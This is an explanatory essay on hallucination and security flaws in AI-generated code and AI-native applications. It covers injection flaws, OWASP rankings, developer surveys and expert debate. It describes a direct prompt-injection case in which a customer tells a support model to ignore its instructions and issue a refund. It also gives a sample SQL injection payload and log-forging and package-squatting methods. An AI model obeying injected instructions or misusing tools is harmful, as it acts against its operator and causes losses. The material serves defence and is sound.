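# Hallucination and Security Flaws in AI-Generated Code: Are They the Main Obstacles to Building AI-Native Applications?

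## What AI-native applications are, and how a language model can fail in them

An AI-native application is software designed from the start around a language model, which answers users, makes decisions or calls other programs while the software runs. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Language models also write a growing share of code, including code for applications that contain no AI. These two uses are separate, but one product often involves both, since a team that builds an application around a model will usually have a model write much of the code too.

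Developers who work this way commonly worry that models state false things as if they were true, and that the code models write can contain flaws that let an attacker in. Whether these are the main obstacles to AI-native software depends on how often each problem occurs, how much harm it does, and how well the known remedies work. People use "AI errors" to describe several different kinds of failure, which need to be separated before any of the numbers make sense.

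### What makes an application AI-native

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model, given the beginning of a text, assigns a high probability to what came next. To write a reply, the model picks a next token (a word or a fragment of one), adds it to the text, and repeats. Code is also text, so the model generates it the same way. The procedure itself doesn't check whether a statement is true, and a false statement can be as fluent as a true one.

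A model on its own only produces text. It can act because the software around it reads that text and carries out the requests in it. For example, if the model writes a request to look up an order, in a format the programmers have set, the software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. Engineers call the functions a model can request this way "tools", and they use "agent" for a model that works through a task over many steps using tools. A coding agent uses tools to read, edit and run code with little human input.

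The term "AI-native" came from industry and has no settled meaning. *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 106 blog posts, articles and project documents to see how practitioners use it. The most common element in the definitions they found was that AI is the founding principle of the design. They contrast this with AI-enabled software, which adds AI features to a product that already works. By their test, an AI-enabled application keeps its core function when the model is removed, while an AI-native one stops working. Google Search would still be a search engine without its AI-written answers, but Perplexity, which exists to give answers directly, would have little left without its model.

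Sapphire Ventures, a venture capital firm, expects an AI-native product to include some AI technology of its own, such as a model the company has tuned further. A simple product built on a rented model would not fit this definition well, though it easily passes the removal test. Looser usage is also common. Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot*, a software vendor's survey report, illustrates the rise of AI-native applications with the finding that 61% of new enterprise applications are "designed with AI components in mind", a description that would include much software that is merely AI-enabled. The removal test is the most useful definition here because it identifies the applications in which a failure of the model is a failure of the product.

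### One application, four failures

Suppose an online kitchenware shop builds a customer-support application. Customers type questions into a chat window. A language model reads each question, looks up the customer's orders in a database, consults the shop's return policy, and writes a reply. It can also issue refunds. A coding agent wrote most of the application's code, including an ordinary web page where customers search their past orders.

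A language model can introduce flaws into the application before release, through the code it writes. Suppose the coding agent calls a function named `latest_order_for_email` that doesn't exist in the database library. The program stops with an error the first time that line runs. Elsewhere, the agent writes a search page that inserts whatever the customer types directly into a database query. Ordinary searches work, but a malicious customer can type text that changes the query to return everyone's orders.

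The model can also do damage after the application is released, through its answers and actions. For example, a customer might ask whether she can return an opened blender after three weeks, and the model might tell her she has sixty days when the policy allows fourteen. Another customer might write in a complaint that the assistant must ignore its earlier instructions and refund the order in full, and the model might then call the refund tool.

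Failures in code and failures in live output need different remedies. People can read, test and scan code before release, and a repaired line stays repaired until somebody changes it. The model generates a new answer for each request, from inputs nobody saw in advance, so a programmer cannot correct the wrong answer about the blender by fixing a faulty line. Cao and colleagues accordingly describe hallucination in AI-native applications as an intrinsic feature rather than a code defect, and conclude that quality work has to move from eliminating defects towards managing uncertainty. They studied blogs and project documentation, which are good evidence of how builders think about the problem but little evidence of its size. A common countermeasure in those documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application fetches relevant text, here the return policy, and adds it to the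 model's input so that the model can base its answer on it.

Either kind of damage can occur without the other. Bad generated code can damage a payroll program that contains no AI, and a support application written entirely by humans can still give a customer the false sixty-day promise.

### Hallucination and vulnerability

A hallucination is model output that reads as if it were true but is false or refers to something that does not exist. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker read, change or stop something they should not be able to. Whether output is false is a separate question from whether an attacker can exploit it, and the two problems mostly do not overlap.

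| Failure in the support application | Where it arises | Hallucination? | Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function that does not exist | Generated code | Yes | No |
| Search text pasted into a database query | Generated code | No | Yes |
| Wrong return period | Running application | Yes | No |
| Refund after an injected instruction | Running application | No | Yes |
| Installation of a package that does not exist | Generated code | Yes | Yes, once an attacker claims the name |

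The last row is the main overlap between hallucination and security flaws. Programmers usually install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries. A package hallucination is generated code or advice that names a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But many registries let anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. A developer who then follows the model's advice installs the malicious code.

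Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list invented package names among the security risks of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, alongside outdated dependencies and flaws that the tool reproduces from its training data. These reproduced flaws explain why most vulnerable code involves no invention. The shop's search page uses real functions, correct syntax and an insecure pattern that human programmers have published many times. A model that never called a nonexistent function could still write such pages, so eliminating hallucination would leave most of the security problem unsolved.

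Hallucinations and security flaws can also overlap in a less visible way. The coding agent might assure the developer that the database library cleans customer input automatically when it does not. The false statement harms nobody by itself, but a developer who believes it will leave the vulnerability unfixed.

### Four common flaws in code

Security specialists use two public catalogues of flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, numbers each kind of flaw. The other catalogue, CVE, numbers individual vulnerabilities in specific products. The flaw in the shop's search page is an instance of CWE-89, but it would probably never get a CVE record, because those mostly cover products that many organisations use.

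The OWASP Top 10, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks the most serious risks in web applications. The current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), groups 248 CWEs into ten categories. OWASP chose eight of the categories from test data on more than 2.8 million applications and two from a survey of practitioners, reasoning that test data reflect the past and miss risks that can't yet be tested for automatically.

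Four flaws turn up again and again in research on generated code. SQL injection, CWE-89, is the one in the search page. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to most databases, and the page builds its question by gluing the customer's text into a template:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'maria' AND item = '[search text]'
```

If Maria types *kettle*, she sees her kettle. If she types `kettle' OR 'a'='a`, her quotation mark closes the text early and the remainder becomes part of the command:

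```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'maria' AND item = 'kettle' OR 'a'='a'
```

The letter *a* always equals itself, so the condition holds for every row, and Maria sees every customer's orders. This follows an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, which also shows an input that ends the query and adds a command to delete the data. That second attack works on database servers that accept several commands at once. The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the template with placeholders and passes the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

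Cross-site scripting works the same way in a browser. Suppose a customer's message contains a program in JavaScript, the language browsers run, and the shop's staff page displays the message without first converting its special characters into harmless text. When an employee opens the message, the browser runs the program with that employee's access. OWASP puts both flaws in its injection category, but it describes cross-site scripting as frequent and low in impact and SQL injection as rarer and high in impact, so a count of flaws that treats them alike can mislead.

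Log injection (CWE-117) lets an attacker falsify an application's logs. MITRE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* defines it as building a log message from outside input without neutralising special elements, and gives "log forging" as a synonym. If the shop logs each failed login with the name the visitor typed, a visitor can type a name, a line break, and a fake entry that records a successful login by the manager. Anyone who later investigates will see a login that never happened. Removing or encoding line breaks prevents this version of the attack.

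Unlike the other three, weak cryptography can be exploited without hostile input passing through the program. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* describes the category as weak, outdated or badly implemented encryption, poor handling of keys, and sensitive data sent unencrypted. The shop might scramble its customers' passwords with MD5, a function from the early 1990s. Customers would notice nothing because they could still log in normally, but a thief who stole the database could try billions of guesses a second because MD5 runs so fast on modern hardware.

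### Checking code before release

A program with any of these four flaws still does what its owner asked for, so it passes an ordinary test, such as one that checks that Maria's search finds Maria's kettle. For that reason, many studies of generated code score function and security separately. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks in which the code does what the task required, the security pass rate is the share in which it passes the study's security check, and the joint pass rate is the share in which it does both. If a model's code works in eight of ten tasks and passes the security check in six, the joint rate could be anything from 40% to 60%, depending on how many tasks pass both.

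Static analysis automatically inspects code for known flaw patterns without running it. A scanner can follow the customer's text from the search box into the query and flag the line. Formal verification goes further by having a computer check a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property, for instance that no search ever returns another customer's order. The proof covers only that property, so its usefulness depends heavily on which properties someone thought to state.

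Neither method says anything about the sixty-day promise, or about the refund.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The support application gives the model a single text containing the shop's instructions, the return policy, the order records and the customer's message. OWASP (2023) distinguished direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model and overrides the operator's instructions, from indirect injection, which works through outside material that the model reads. The customer who demanded a refund in the chat window used direct injection. He could also have hidden the demand in a product review, if the application includes reviews in the model's input.

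Prompt injection sounds similar to SQL injection, and in both cases a system treats data as a command. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model has no such built-in distinction and only predicts the next token from the text it is given. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or try to detect attacks, and some of these measures make attacks harder. However, they don't build the distinction into the model itself, and David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix. The argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't prove that all future models will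 have the same weakness.

On this view, it is better to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that a stranger can talk into misusing its privileges, and to limit what it can do. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party have only that party's privileges. In the shop, a model reading Maria's message could see only Maria's orders, and the refund tool, written in ordinary code, would check each request against the policy before any money moved. An attacker might still fool the model but would gain very little.

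Prompt injection is a risk of the running application, not of generated code, because the weakness lies in how the model processes text. The shop could still lose the refund even if its programmers wrote every line by hand and avoided all four flaws above. However, the code determines how far the damage spreads.

A coding agent is itself a running application with a language model inside. Haque and colleagues summarise experiments by Heibel and colleagues on seven models, in which simple malicious prompts led the models to write vulnerable code that still worked correctly. An attack on a running agent can therefore leave an ordinary vulnerability in the program it is writing.

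OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, and the August 2026 edition again ranks prompt injection first. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the list if it were based on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks are publicly reported. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat.

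Excessive agency, where a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. Misinformation, OWASP's broader category that includes hallucination, shows the opposite pattern to prompt injection. It ranks only seventh, although Coker reports that it is among the leading risks by number of incidents.

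## What developers say worries them most

Surveys only partly support the common claim that developers worry most about hallucination and security. Hallucination comes first among developers' main frustrations with AI tools. But when Sonar, a software company, asked developers about generated code, leaks of sensitive data came first, and vulnerabilities in the code ranked below two worries about people losing skills and understanding. When web developers chose among the risks of AI in general, job loss came first.

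### Concerns about generated code

The most detailed figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people online who had used AI in their work during the previous year, most of them software engineers. It asked how concerned they were about each item on a list "when it comes to AI-assisted or generated code today". The table gives the share who answered "extremely" or "very" concerned for the ten highest-scoring items.

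| Concern | All respondents | Small and medium companies | Companies with over 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive company or customer data | 57% | 54% | 61% |
| Over-reliance on AI, so that the team understands its code less well | 53% | 56% | 53% |
| Loss of the developers' own coding skills | 48% | 49% | 47% |
| New or subtle vulnerabilities | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| Severe vulnerabilities | 44% | 46% | 45% |
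| Functional correctness | 43% | 44% | 43% |
| AI tools lacking context about the project | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Drift from the intended design | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Breach of licences or intellectual property | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Different results from identical prompts | 35% | 29% | 39% |

Sonar's conclusion that security is developers' biggest concern depends on what "exposure of sensitive data" means. The phrase could cover generated code that leaks customer records, which would be a vulnerability, or a developer pasting those records into a chatbot, which has nothing to do with the quality of the code. Sonar warns about the second risk elsewhere in the report, where it finds that 35% of developers use their AI tools through personal accounts that their employers don't control. The question didn't separate the two, so nobody can tell how many respondents had insecure code in mind. The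 items that clearly concern insecure code rank fourth and fifth.

The order of the middle items is uncertain. Loss of skills, subtle vulnerabilities, severe vulnerabilities and correctness all lie within five percentage points of each other, and even a random sample of 1,149 people would have a margin of error of about three points. In small and medium companies, over-reliance ranks above data exposure. Still, roughly half of these developers were seriously worried about vulnerabilities, and about as many were worried about becoming worse programmers.

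The survey's published list does not include hallucination, so hallucination could not have come first. The nearest item is functional correctness, at 43%, which covers ordinary mistakes as well as hallucinations.

Direct and indirect prompt injection were both on the list, but neither reached the top ten. About a third of respondents in large companies and a quarter in smaller ones were very or extremely concerned about each form. OWASP's specialists rank prompt injection first. Developers may underrate it, but Sonar asked them about generated code, and prompt injection mainly threatens running applications.

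Far fewer developers reported harm from AI than worried about it. Sonar also asked how AI had affected their team's "technical debt", the shortcuts and flaws in existing code that somebody will have to repair later. Of the respondents, 17% said that AI had increased security vulnerabilities, and 18% said that it had reduced them. These figures are based on impressions rather than counts of incidents, and a team can't report a vulnerability it hasn't found.

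### Pain points with AI tools

Hallucination ranks highest as a concern in surveys about everyday use. Devographics, which also runs the State of JavaScript survey, surveyed 7,258 web developers in spring 2026 for its second State of Web Dev AI survey. Bos and Tolinski (2026) reported in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of their web development podcast, that "hallucinations and inaccuracies" was the most common pain point, followed by code quality. Greif (2026), the survey's author, also listed rising costs among the top pain points in the talk *The State of AI for Web Development*.

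TokyoDev, a job site for software developers in Japan, found the same top two problems in its 2025 survey (*AI Usage*). It asked, "What are your top pain points when it comes to using AI tools?" and let respondents choose up to three answers. Hallucination and inaccuracies came first and code quality second, among both men and women.

The TokyoDev and Devographics surveys are not fully independent, so their matching results are weaker confirmation than they would otherwise be. Several of TokyoDev's other questions match the Devographics questionnaire word for word, including the one on how much of a respondent's code AI generates, and the labels of the leading pain points match as well. If the shared wording makes respondents more likely to choose hallucination, it biases both results.

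TokyoDev's survey offered ten answers besides "other", including lack of context, privacy, ethics, environmental impact, cost and copyright, but not security flaws. A developer whose main fear was SQL injection had to choose code quality or write in an answer. Sonar's survey left out hallucination, so neither survey can show whether hallucination or security flaws worry developers more.

Whether a survey lists an answer can greatly change how many people choose it. In the Devographics results, the share of respondents who use AI for code review rose from under 10% in 2025 to 68% in 2026. Bos and Tolinski found the jump unbelievable, and Tolinski guessed that code review had been a write-in answer the year before. If so, most of the rise came from adding code review to the listed options.

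The surveys also count answers differently. Sonar's results include every item a developer is very concerned about, while TokyoDev's include at most three per developer. Sonar's results therefore show how widespread each serious worry is, and TokyoDev's show which worries developers put ahead of others. The same item could easily rank first in one survey and fourth in the other.

### Worries about AI in general

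Devographics asked separately, "Which of these general AI risks and issues are you most concerned about?" *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reported that job loss came first. According to Bos and Tolinski, 45% chose military use of AI and 40% its environmental impact. The same respondents had named hallucination as their main pain point. These answers are compatible, since a developer can lose time to invented function names and also worry about redundancy.

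Greif thinks military use scored high partly because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news when people filled out the survey.

The worries developers report also depend on who is surveyed. In TokyoDev's survey, only 19% saw AI as a threat to their job security. Women were more likely than men to name ethical concerns (36% against 19%), privacy (32% against 21%) and environmental impact (28% against 18%). *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports a similar gap in the Devographics data, where 58% of women and non-binary respondents were concerned about AI's use of resources, against 37% of men.

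The 2025 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found broadly similar concerns to Sonar's. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes developers' fears as centred on losing control, alongside code quality, reliability, security and their own sense of competence. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) counts 24,534 developers who answered between April and June 2025, weighted by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. "Losing control" is a broad term, though, and could cover most of the items in Sonar's table.

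### Trust depends on checking

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest recent survey. It received 30,903 responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August 2026. It asked, among much else, "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" at work, and 14,304 people answered. Stack Overflow (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
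| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 figure of 87% for trust in AI combines every answer that includes some trust, even from developers who trust it with nothing riskier than renaming a variable. Stack Overflow calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025, but the 2025 survey offered different answer choices. Trust may well have risen, since the models have improved a great deal, but these two figures aren't comparable enough to measure the increase.

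The largest group trusted AI only if they could check its output. Developers use AI in ways that fit this. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A developer who knows the area can spot a wrong answer quickly, whereas a mistake on a live system can reach customers before anyone has looked at it. The 20% figure may also reflect that many developers never run live systems and many companies wouldn't give an AI tool access to them.

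Stack Overflow also asked about reasons to avoid AI. According to Antipov (2026) in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a Russian news report on the survey, almost 59% of respondents named a reason to avoid AI deliberately at work or in their studies. No single reason dominated. The most common, at 17.1%, was the fear of losing professional skills or of training one's own replacement, which ranked ahead of concerns about accuracy.

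Many developers use AI tools despite these worries. In the same survey, 62% viewed AI tools at work favourably. Among Sonar's respondents, 73% said their team or company used AI in work on customer-facing software, and 58% said the same of business-critical services. If developers' worries are an obstacle, they mostly slow the work down and limit what developers hand over to AI.

### People who build AI applications

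These surveys all covered AI as a tool for programmers. A developer who uses an assistant to write a payroll program can answer every question without having built an AI-native application, so the results provide little evidence about the obstacles to building one.

In a Morning Consult survey for IBM of 1,063 developers of AI applications, the leading problems were the lack of a standard development process and the lack of traceability, rather than hallucination or security. Traceability is the ability to trace an output back to the data and steps that produced it. Both problems are related to hallucination, since a team that can't trace a wrong answer will struggle to prevent the next one. But they concern how the work is organised, and a more accurate model would not fully solve them.

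The practitioners' documents that Cao and colleagues reviewed give hallucination a larger part, but they don't rank it against other problems.

Harness's survey covers AI-native applications directly, but its 500 respondents were security practitioners. Their job is to look for security problems, so they would probably rank security near the top whatever developers thought. The survey is better evidence of security departments' concerns than of developers'.

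There is therefore much less evidence on developers building AI-native software than on users of coding tools. Developer surveys cited to show that hallucination is the main obstacle to building such software usually report answers to a different question.

### Who answered, and who paid

None of the large surveys drew a random sample of developers. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide. JetBrains acknowledges a similar bias toward its own customers. In the introduction to its results, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), Devographics warns that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill out a survey about it.

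Sonar's survey excluded anyone who hadn't used AI at work in the past year. That left out developers who had avoided AI for fear of insecure code, so the survey may understate how common that fear is. The company also recruited partly among people who already follow its products. In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, Sonar thanks members of its user forum for taking part. People who use a code-checking tool may care more than average about flaws in code, which would raise the share who report worrying about them.

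Several sponsors sell products meant to fix the problem they measured. Sonar's report ends with a chapter recommending its own static analysis product, SonarQube, as "the essential verification layer for AI code". Harness sells security software, and IBM sells tools for governing AI systems. Stack Overflow licenses its archive to AI companies as verified knowledge that makes models more trustworthy. It also reports that 93% of respondents think checking AI answers "all comes down to citing your sources", but those respondents only called source citations at least somewhat important.

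A company's commercial interest can influence which questions it asks and how it interprets the answers, even when its numbers are accurate. *Managing the tricky relationship between AI and code security*, an article by Okuneva, a product marketing manager at Sonar, reports that only 28% of developers use AI agents to repair vulnerabilities. Okuneva interprets this as a lack of confidence in AI's ability to solve the problems it may create, and recommends SonarQube. Yet in Sonar's data, 48% of developers who had used agents for these repairs rated them effective. The rating for debugging was about the same (47%), but 44% of developers used agents for it. Low confidence may partly explain the lower use for vulnerabilities, but so may the fact that many developers are seldom asked to patch them.

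Sonar's finding that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" generated code to work also needs careful interpretation. Respondents rated how much they agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, and the 96% includes everyone who didn't completely agree, even those who "somewhat" agreed. Few careful programmers would completely agree with the same statement about a colleague's code or their own.

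### Why the same two worries keep coming up

Developers point to code that looks right but isn't. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI "often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable", and 53% said such code had added to their team's technical debt, the most common complaint on the survey's list. The same complaint appeared in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) describes developers worn down by code that was "almost right, but not quite". Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools rose that year while trust in them fell.

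People tend to agree with survey statements, so the 61% is probably somewhat inflated. Sonar's respondents also agreed with statements favorable to AI, and 82% said it helps them code faster. But the 53% came from a list of several possible harms, where the share who chose "looked correct but was not reliable" was 24 points higher than the share who chose "unreliable or buggy code". This suggests that the misleading appearance bothers developers more than the error does.

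Askayo offers the same explanation for the Devographics result, that hallucinations frustrate developers so much because the wrong answers sound completely confident and give no sign of the mistake. This is plausible, but it is one blogger's interpretation of a multiple-choice answer.

Mistakes can go unnoticed for longer when the code looks correct. In the kitchenware shop, the developer would find the call to a nonexistent function within minutes, but the insecure search page might stay in use for years. Okuneva similarly contrasts code that breaks immediately with code that has hidden flaws, and adds that teams can be tempted to skip a thorough review when code looks plausible.

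This difference probably also explains why the rankings change with the question. Developers asked about "pain points" are likely to think of recent problems, including hallucinations, which are easy to notice, whereas those asked "How concerned are you" are likely to think of the worst that could happen, such as leaked data and undetected vulnerabilities. No survey tested this explanation, but it fits Sonar's results, in which 47% feared subtle vulnerabilities while only 17% thought AI had increased vulnerabilities in their own code.

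Respondents also complain about the work of checking AI code. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that getting good code from AI takes a lot of effort, and more respondents found AI code harder to review than a colleague's code than found it easier. Among those who use AI several times a day, 25% listed correcting or rewriting AI code among their main sources of tedious work, against 15% of those who use it weekly or less. This shows that the burden grows with use, but not that heavy users get worse code, since they have more of it to correct. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), on a survey by the software company Atlassian, reports that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do.

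Hallucinations and security flaws both take a lot of work to check for. To catch a hallucination, a developer has to compare a claim with the documentation or run the code. Ruling out a vulnerability means imagining inputs that no ordinary user would type.

Responsibility is the part of the explanation with the least direct support. A language model can't be dismissed or sued, so when generated code leaks customer data, the developer who approved it and the company that released it have to answer for it. That would give developers a reason to fear rare but serious failures more than their frequency alone would justify. Sonar says developers are now responsible for managing the added risk, but it didn't ask respondents about this. The closest evidence comes from a question about which skills will matter most as AI writes more code. Reviewing and validating AI output came first, with 47%, ahead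 of writing good prompts, with 42%. These answers suggest that developers expect checking to remain their job, but don't show that they fear being blamed.

Hallucination may be prominent in developer surveys partly because people talk about it so much. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, argues in *Concerns beyond accuracy of AI output* that inaccuracy deserves attention because its consequences can be serious, but that the intense focus on it has left little room to ask what else worries developers. Survey writers follow the same discussions as everyone else, so they are likely to include hallucination in the list of answers, and respondents will recognise the word.

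## Four views of how serious the risks are

Surveys of developers' worries are weak evidence of how large the risks are. People who study generated code, write it with models every day, or sell tools for checking it disagree about the size of the risks, and their positions fall roughly into four views that overlap. For example, Chris Wysopal, a prominent proponent of the first view, works for a company that sells a repair tool built on the premise of the fourth.

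### More capable models still write insecure code

Wysopal co-founded Veracode, which sells software for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. In the 1990s he belonged to the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who publicised the risks of insecure software. In an interview for Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025), he attributes insecure generated code to the models' training data. AI companies train largely on open-source code, which anyone can publish without passing a quality test, and much of it is old. Java appeared a few years before anyone discovered SQL injection. Wysopal thinks Java programmers spent about a decade writing code with little thought of such attacks, and that code is still online and available as training data.

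A model that imitates common patterns will therefore produce insecure ones, and ordinary use does little to correct this. A shop owner who asks for a search page doesn't specify how to build the database query, so that is left to the model, and the search works whether or not the query is secure. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) adds that AI companies compete on how quickly their models produce working code, and train them on signals such as whether the code compiles and passes its tests, which insecure code usually does.

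Some flaws are also hard to spot from any single line. A database query built by inserting a customer's text is recognizably unsafe on its own, but in cross-site scripting the dangerous text may enter the program in one file and reach a browser from another, so the model has to trace it through every step in between. Wysopal adds that human programmers often trust whatever comes out of their own database, and that models have learned to write code the same way.

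He says models introduce flaws at about the same rate as people, and he sees the danger in their speed. A team that writes twice as much code with the same density of flaws has twice as many to repair in the same time. This growth is proportional to output, although his interviewer, Justin Beals, calls it exponential. The flaws overwhelm a team if its capacity to repair them grows more slowly than its output.

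People at Veracode disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Wysopal expects it to ease eventually. He suspects that models learned to write code that compiles because the companies checked that projects compiled before training on them, and he thinks they could filter for security in the same way. The company's chief technology officer, writing in TechRadar's *AI models can’t fully understand security*, argues that models cannot understand risk and cannot hold enough of a program in memory to know which data is dangerous. The article's full title adds "and they never will", which is much harder to defend because it infers a permanent limit from the weaknesses of current models. Veracode itself makes an exception for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and suggests that the extra steps act as an internal code review, which would mean the limit is not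 permanent.

Pieter Danhieux, who runs the secure-coding company Secure Code Warrior and has co-written a benchmark with the University of Melbourne, has the milder view. In Computer Weekly's *Secure Code Warrior CEO on surviving the AI ‘vulnerability apocalypse’*, he says he does not think AI can produce code "today" that is both secure and high quality. His company and Veracode both sell remedies for insecure code, so both benefit when customers believe this.

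People who hold this view say less about false output. Cao and colleagues come closest to an equivalent position on it, treating hallucination as intrinsic to AI-native applications. Veracode's technology chief extends the argument to applications in use in one respect, by counting prompt injection among the models' limits.

If this view is right, each new generation of general-purpose models should write code that works better but fails security tests about as often as before, and should do worst on flaws that span several files. A large improvement in security without any training aimed at it would be evidence against this view. An improvement after companies trained models on vetted code would refute the technology chief and support Wysopal.

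### The alarm outruns the evidence

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, makes the best-known case that developers worry about the wrong mistakes. He sells no coding tool, though readers can sponsor him in return for a monthly digest of AI news. *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) starts from the complaint that models invent functions. An invented function causes an error as soon as the line runs. The developer can then fix it or paste the error back into the chat, and a coding agent that runs its own code will often notice and correct the mistake unaided. Willison calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free". Prose can't be checked by running it, so a customer who reads the false sixty-day promise needs outside knowledge to doubt it.

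Willison defines hallucination narrowly, as references to things that don't exist, and separates it from ordinary bugs. The real risk, he writes, is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch, and these "happen all the time". Good variable names and convincing comments make them easier to miss. So Willison supports this view on hallucination but not on the quality of generated code in general. Krycho's rebuttal, *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts in its title Willison's ranking of hallucinations as the least dangerous mistakes, but that ranking is little comfort if the other mistakes are common.

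Willison's argument also has a gap. He counts invented libraries among the harmless hallucinations, but if an attacker has already registered a package under the invented name, the code may run without any error.

Willison has since described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model to earn his trust, at least for kinds of problems he has seen it handle before. He still begins every session with a coding agent by telling it how to run the tests, then has it write a failing test before the code that should pass it.

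Thomas Ptacek, a software developer at the cloud-hosting company Fly.io, defends generated code by comparing it with code written by people. In an essay that Willison (2025) quoted at length, Ptacek points out that developers have always been responsible for the code they accept into a product, whoever wrote it, and he asks critics how they cope with "the chaos human developers turn out on a deadline". As a hosting company, Fly.io has some interest in people writing more software.

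Ptacek's comparison matters for security tests because a model's failure rate shows that using it adds risk only if people do better on the same tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a study of code quality, notes that security benchmarks typically lack a matched set of human-written programs. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Safety* that including one would help people decide whether to use AI, by showing how its code compares with a person's. They add that if the two contain different kinds of flaws, checkers can concentrate on the kinds more common in generated code.

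Researchers can ask for a human baseline without expecting the models to do better than people. *The Illusion of Safety* treats the security of generated code as a serious concern, and *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), another large comparison, calls for stricter safeguards.

The choice of tasks is open to a similar objection. Veracode builds each task so that the code can be written securely or insecurely, tells the model nothing about security, and scans the result. This is a sensible test of what models do by default. But much of the code in an ordinary program, such as a function that sorts products by price, gives the model no chance to introduce any of the four flaws Veracode looks for, so Veracode's failure rate is not the share of all generated code that is vulnerable. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also acknowledges that the company tested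 raw models, without the agents, guardrails and human reviewers that may stand between a model and a released product.

Wysopal accepts the sceptics' main premise, that people write vulnerable code about as often as models do, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Both sides can be correct, because he counts flaws per month, while a sceptic who compares models with people counts flaws per program.

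If this second view is right, generated code should be about as safe as human-written code when both are written for the same tasks and go through the same checks, and security incidents should grow no faster than the amount of software. Matched comparisons would weaken this view if they showed that the models do clearly worse, especially if the difference remained after normal testing.

### People cannot check code fast enough

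Sonar, whose survey found that developers lack trust in generated code, calls the main problem a "verification bottleneck". SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* gives a fuller argument. SRLabs is a security consultancy that audits code, so, like Sonar, it profits if checking code is the bottleneck.

Language models have made it easier to write code and to report flaws in it, but neither makes anyone safer by itself. For an open-source project, someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write and accept a repair, and publish a new release, and then users have to install it. SRLabs argues that human experts limit how fast this can happen. If code and reports arrive faster than the experts can work, teams start trying to close items instead of reducing risk.

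SRLabs illustrates this with the response to Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm wrote to a security mailing list about the three vulnerabilities Anthropic had described as examples. None appeared to have a CVE record, and the fixes for two did not appear in any release at the time. Malcolm asked whether the maintainers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. The month before, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports to reduce the number of poor ones its maintainers had to examine.

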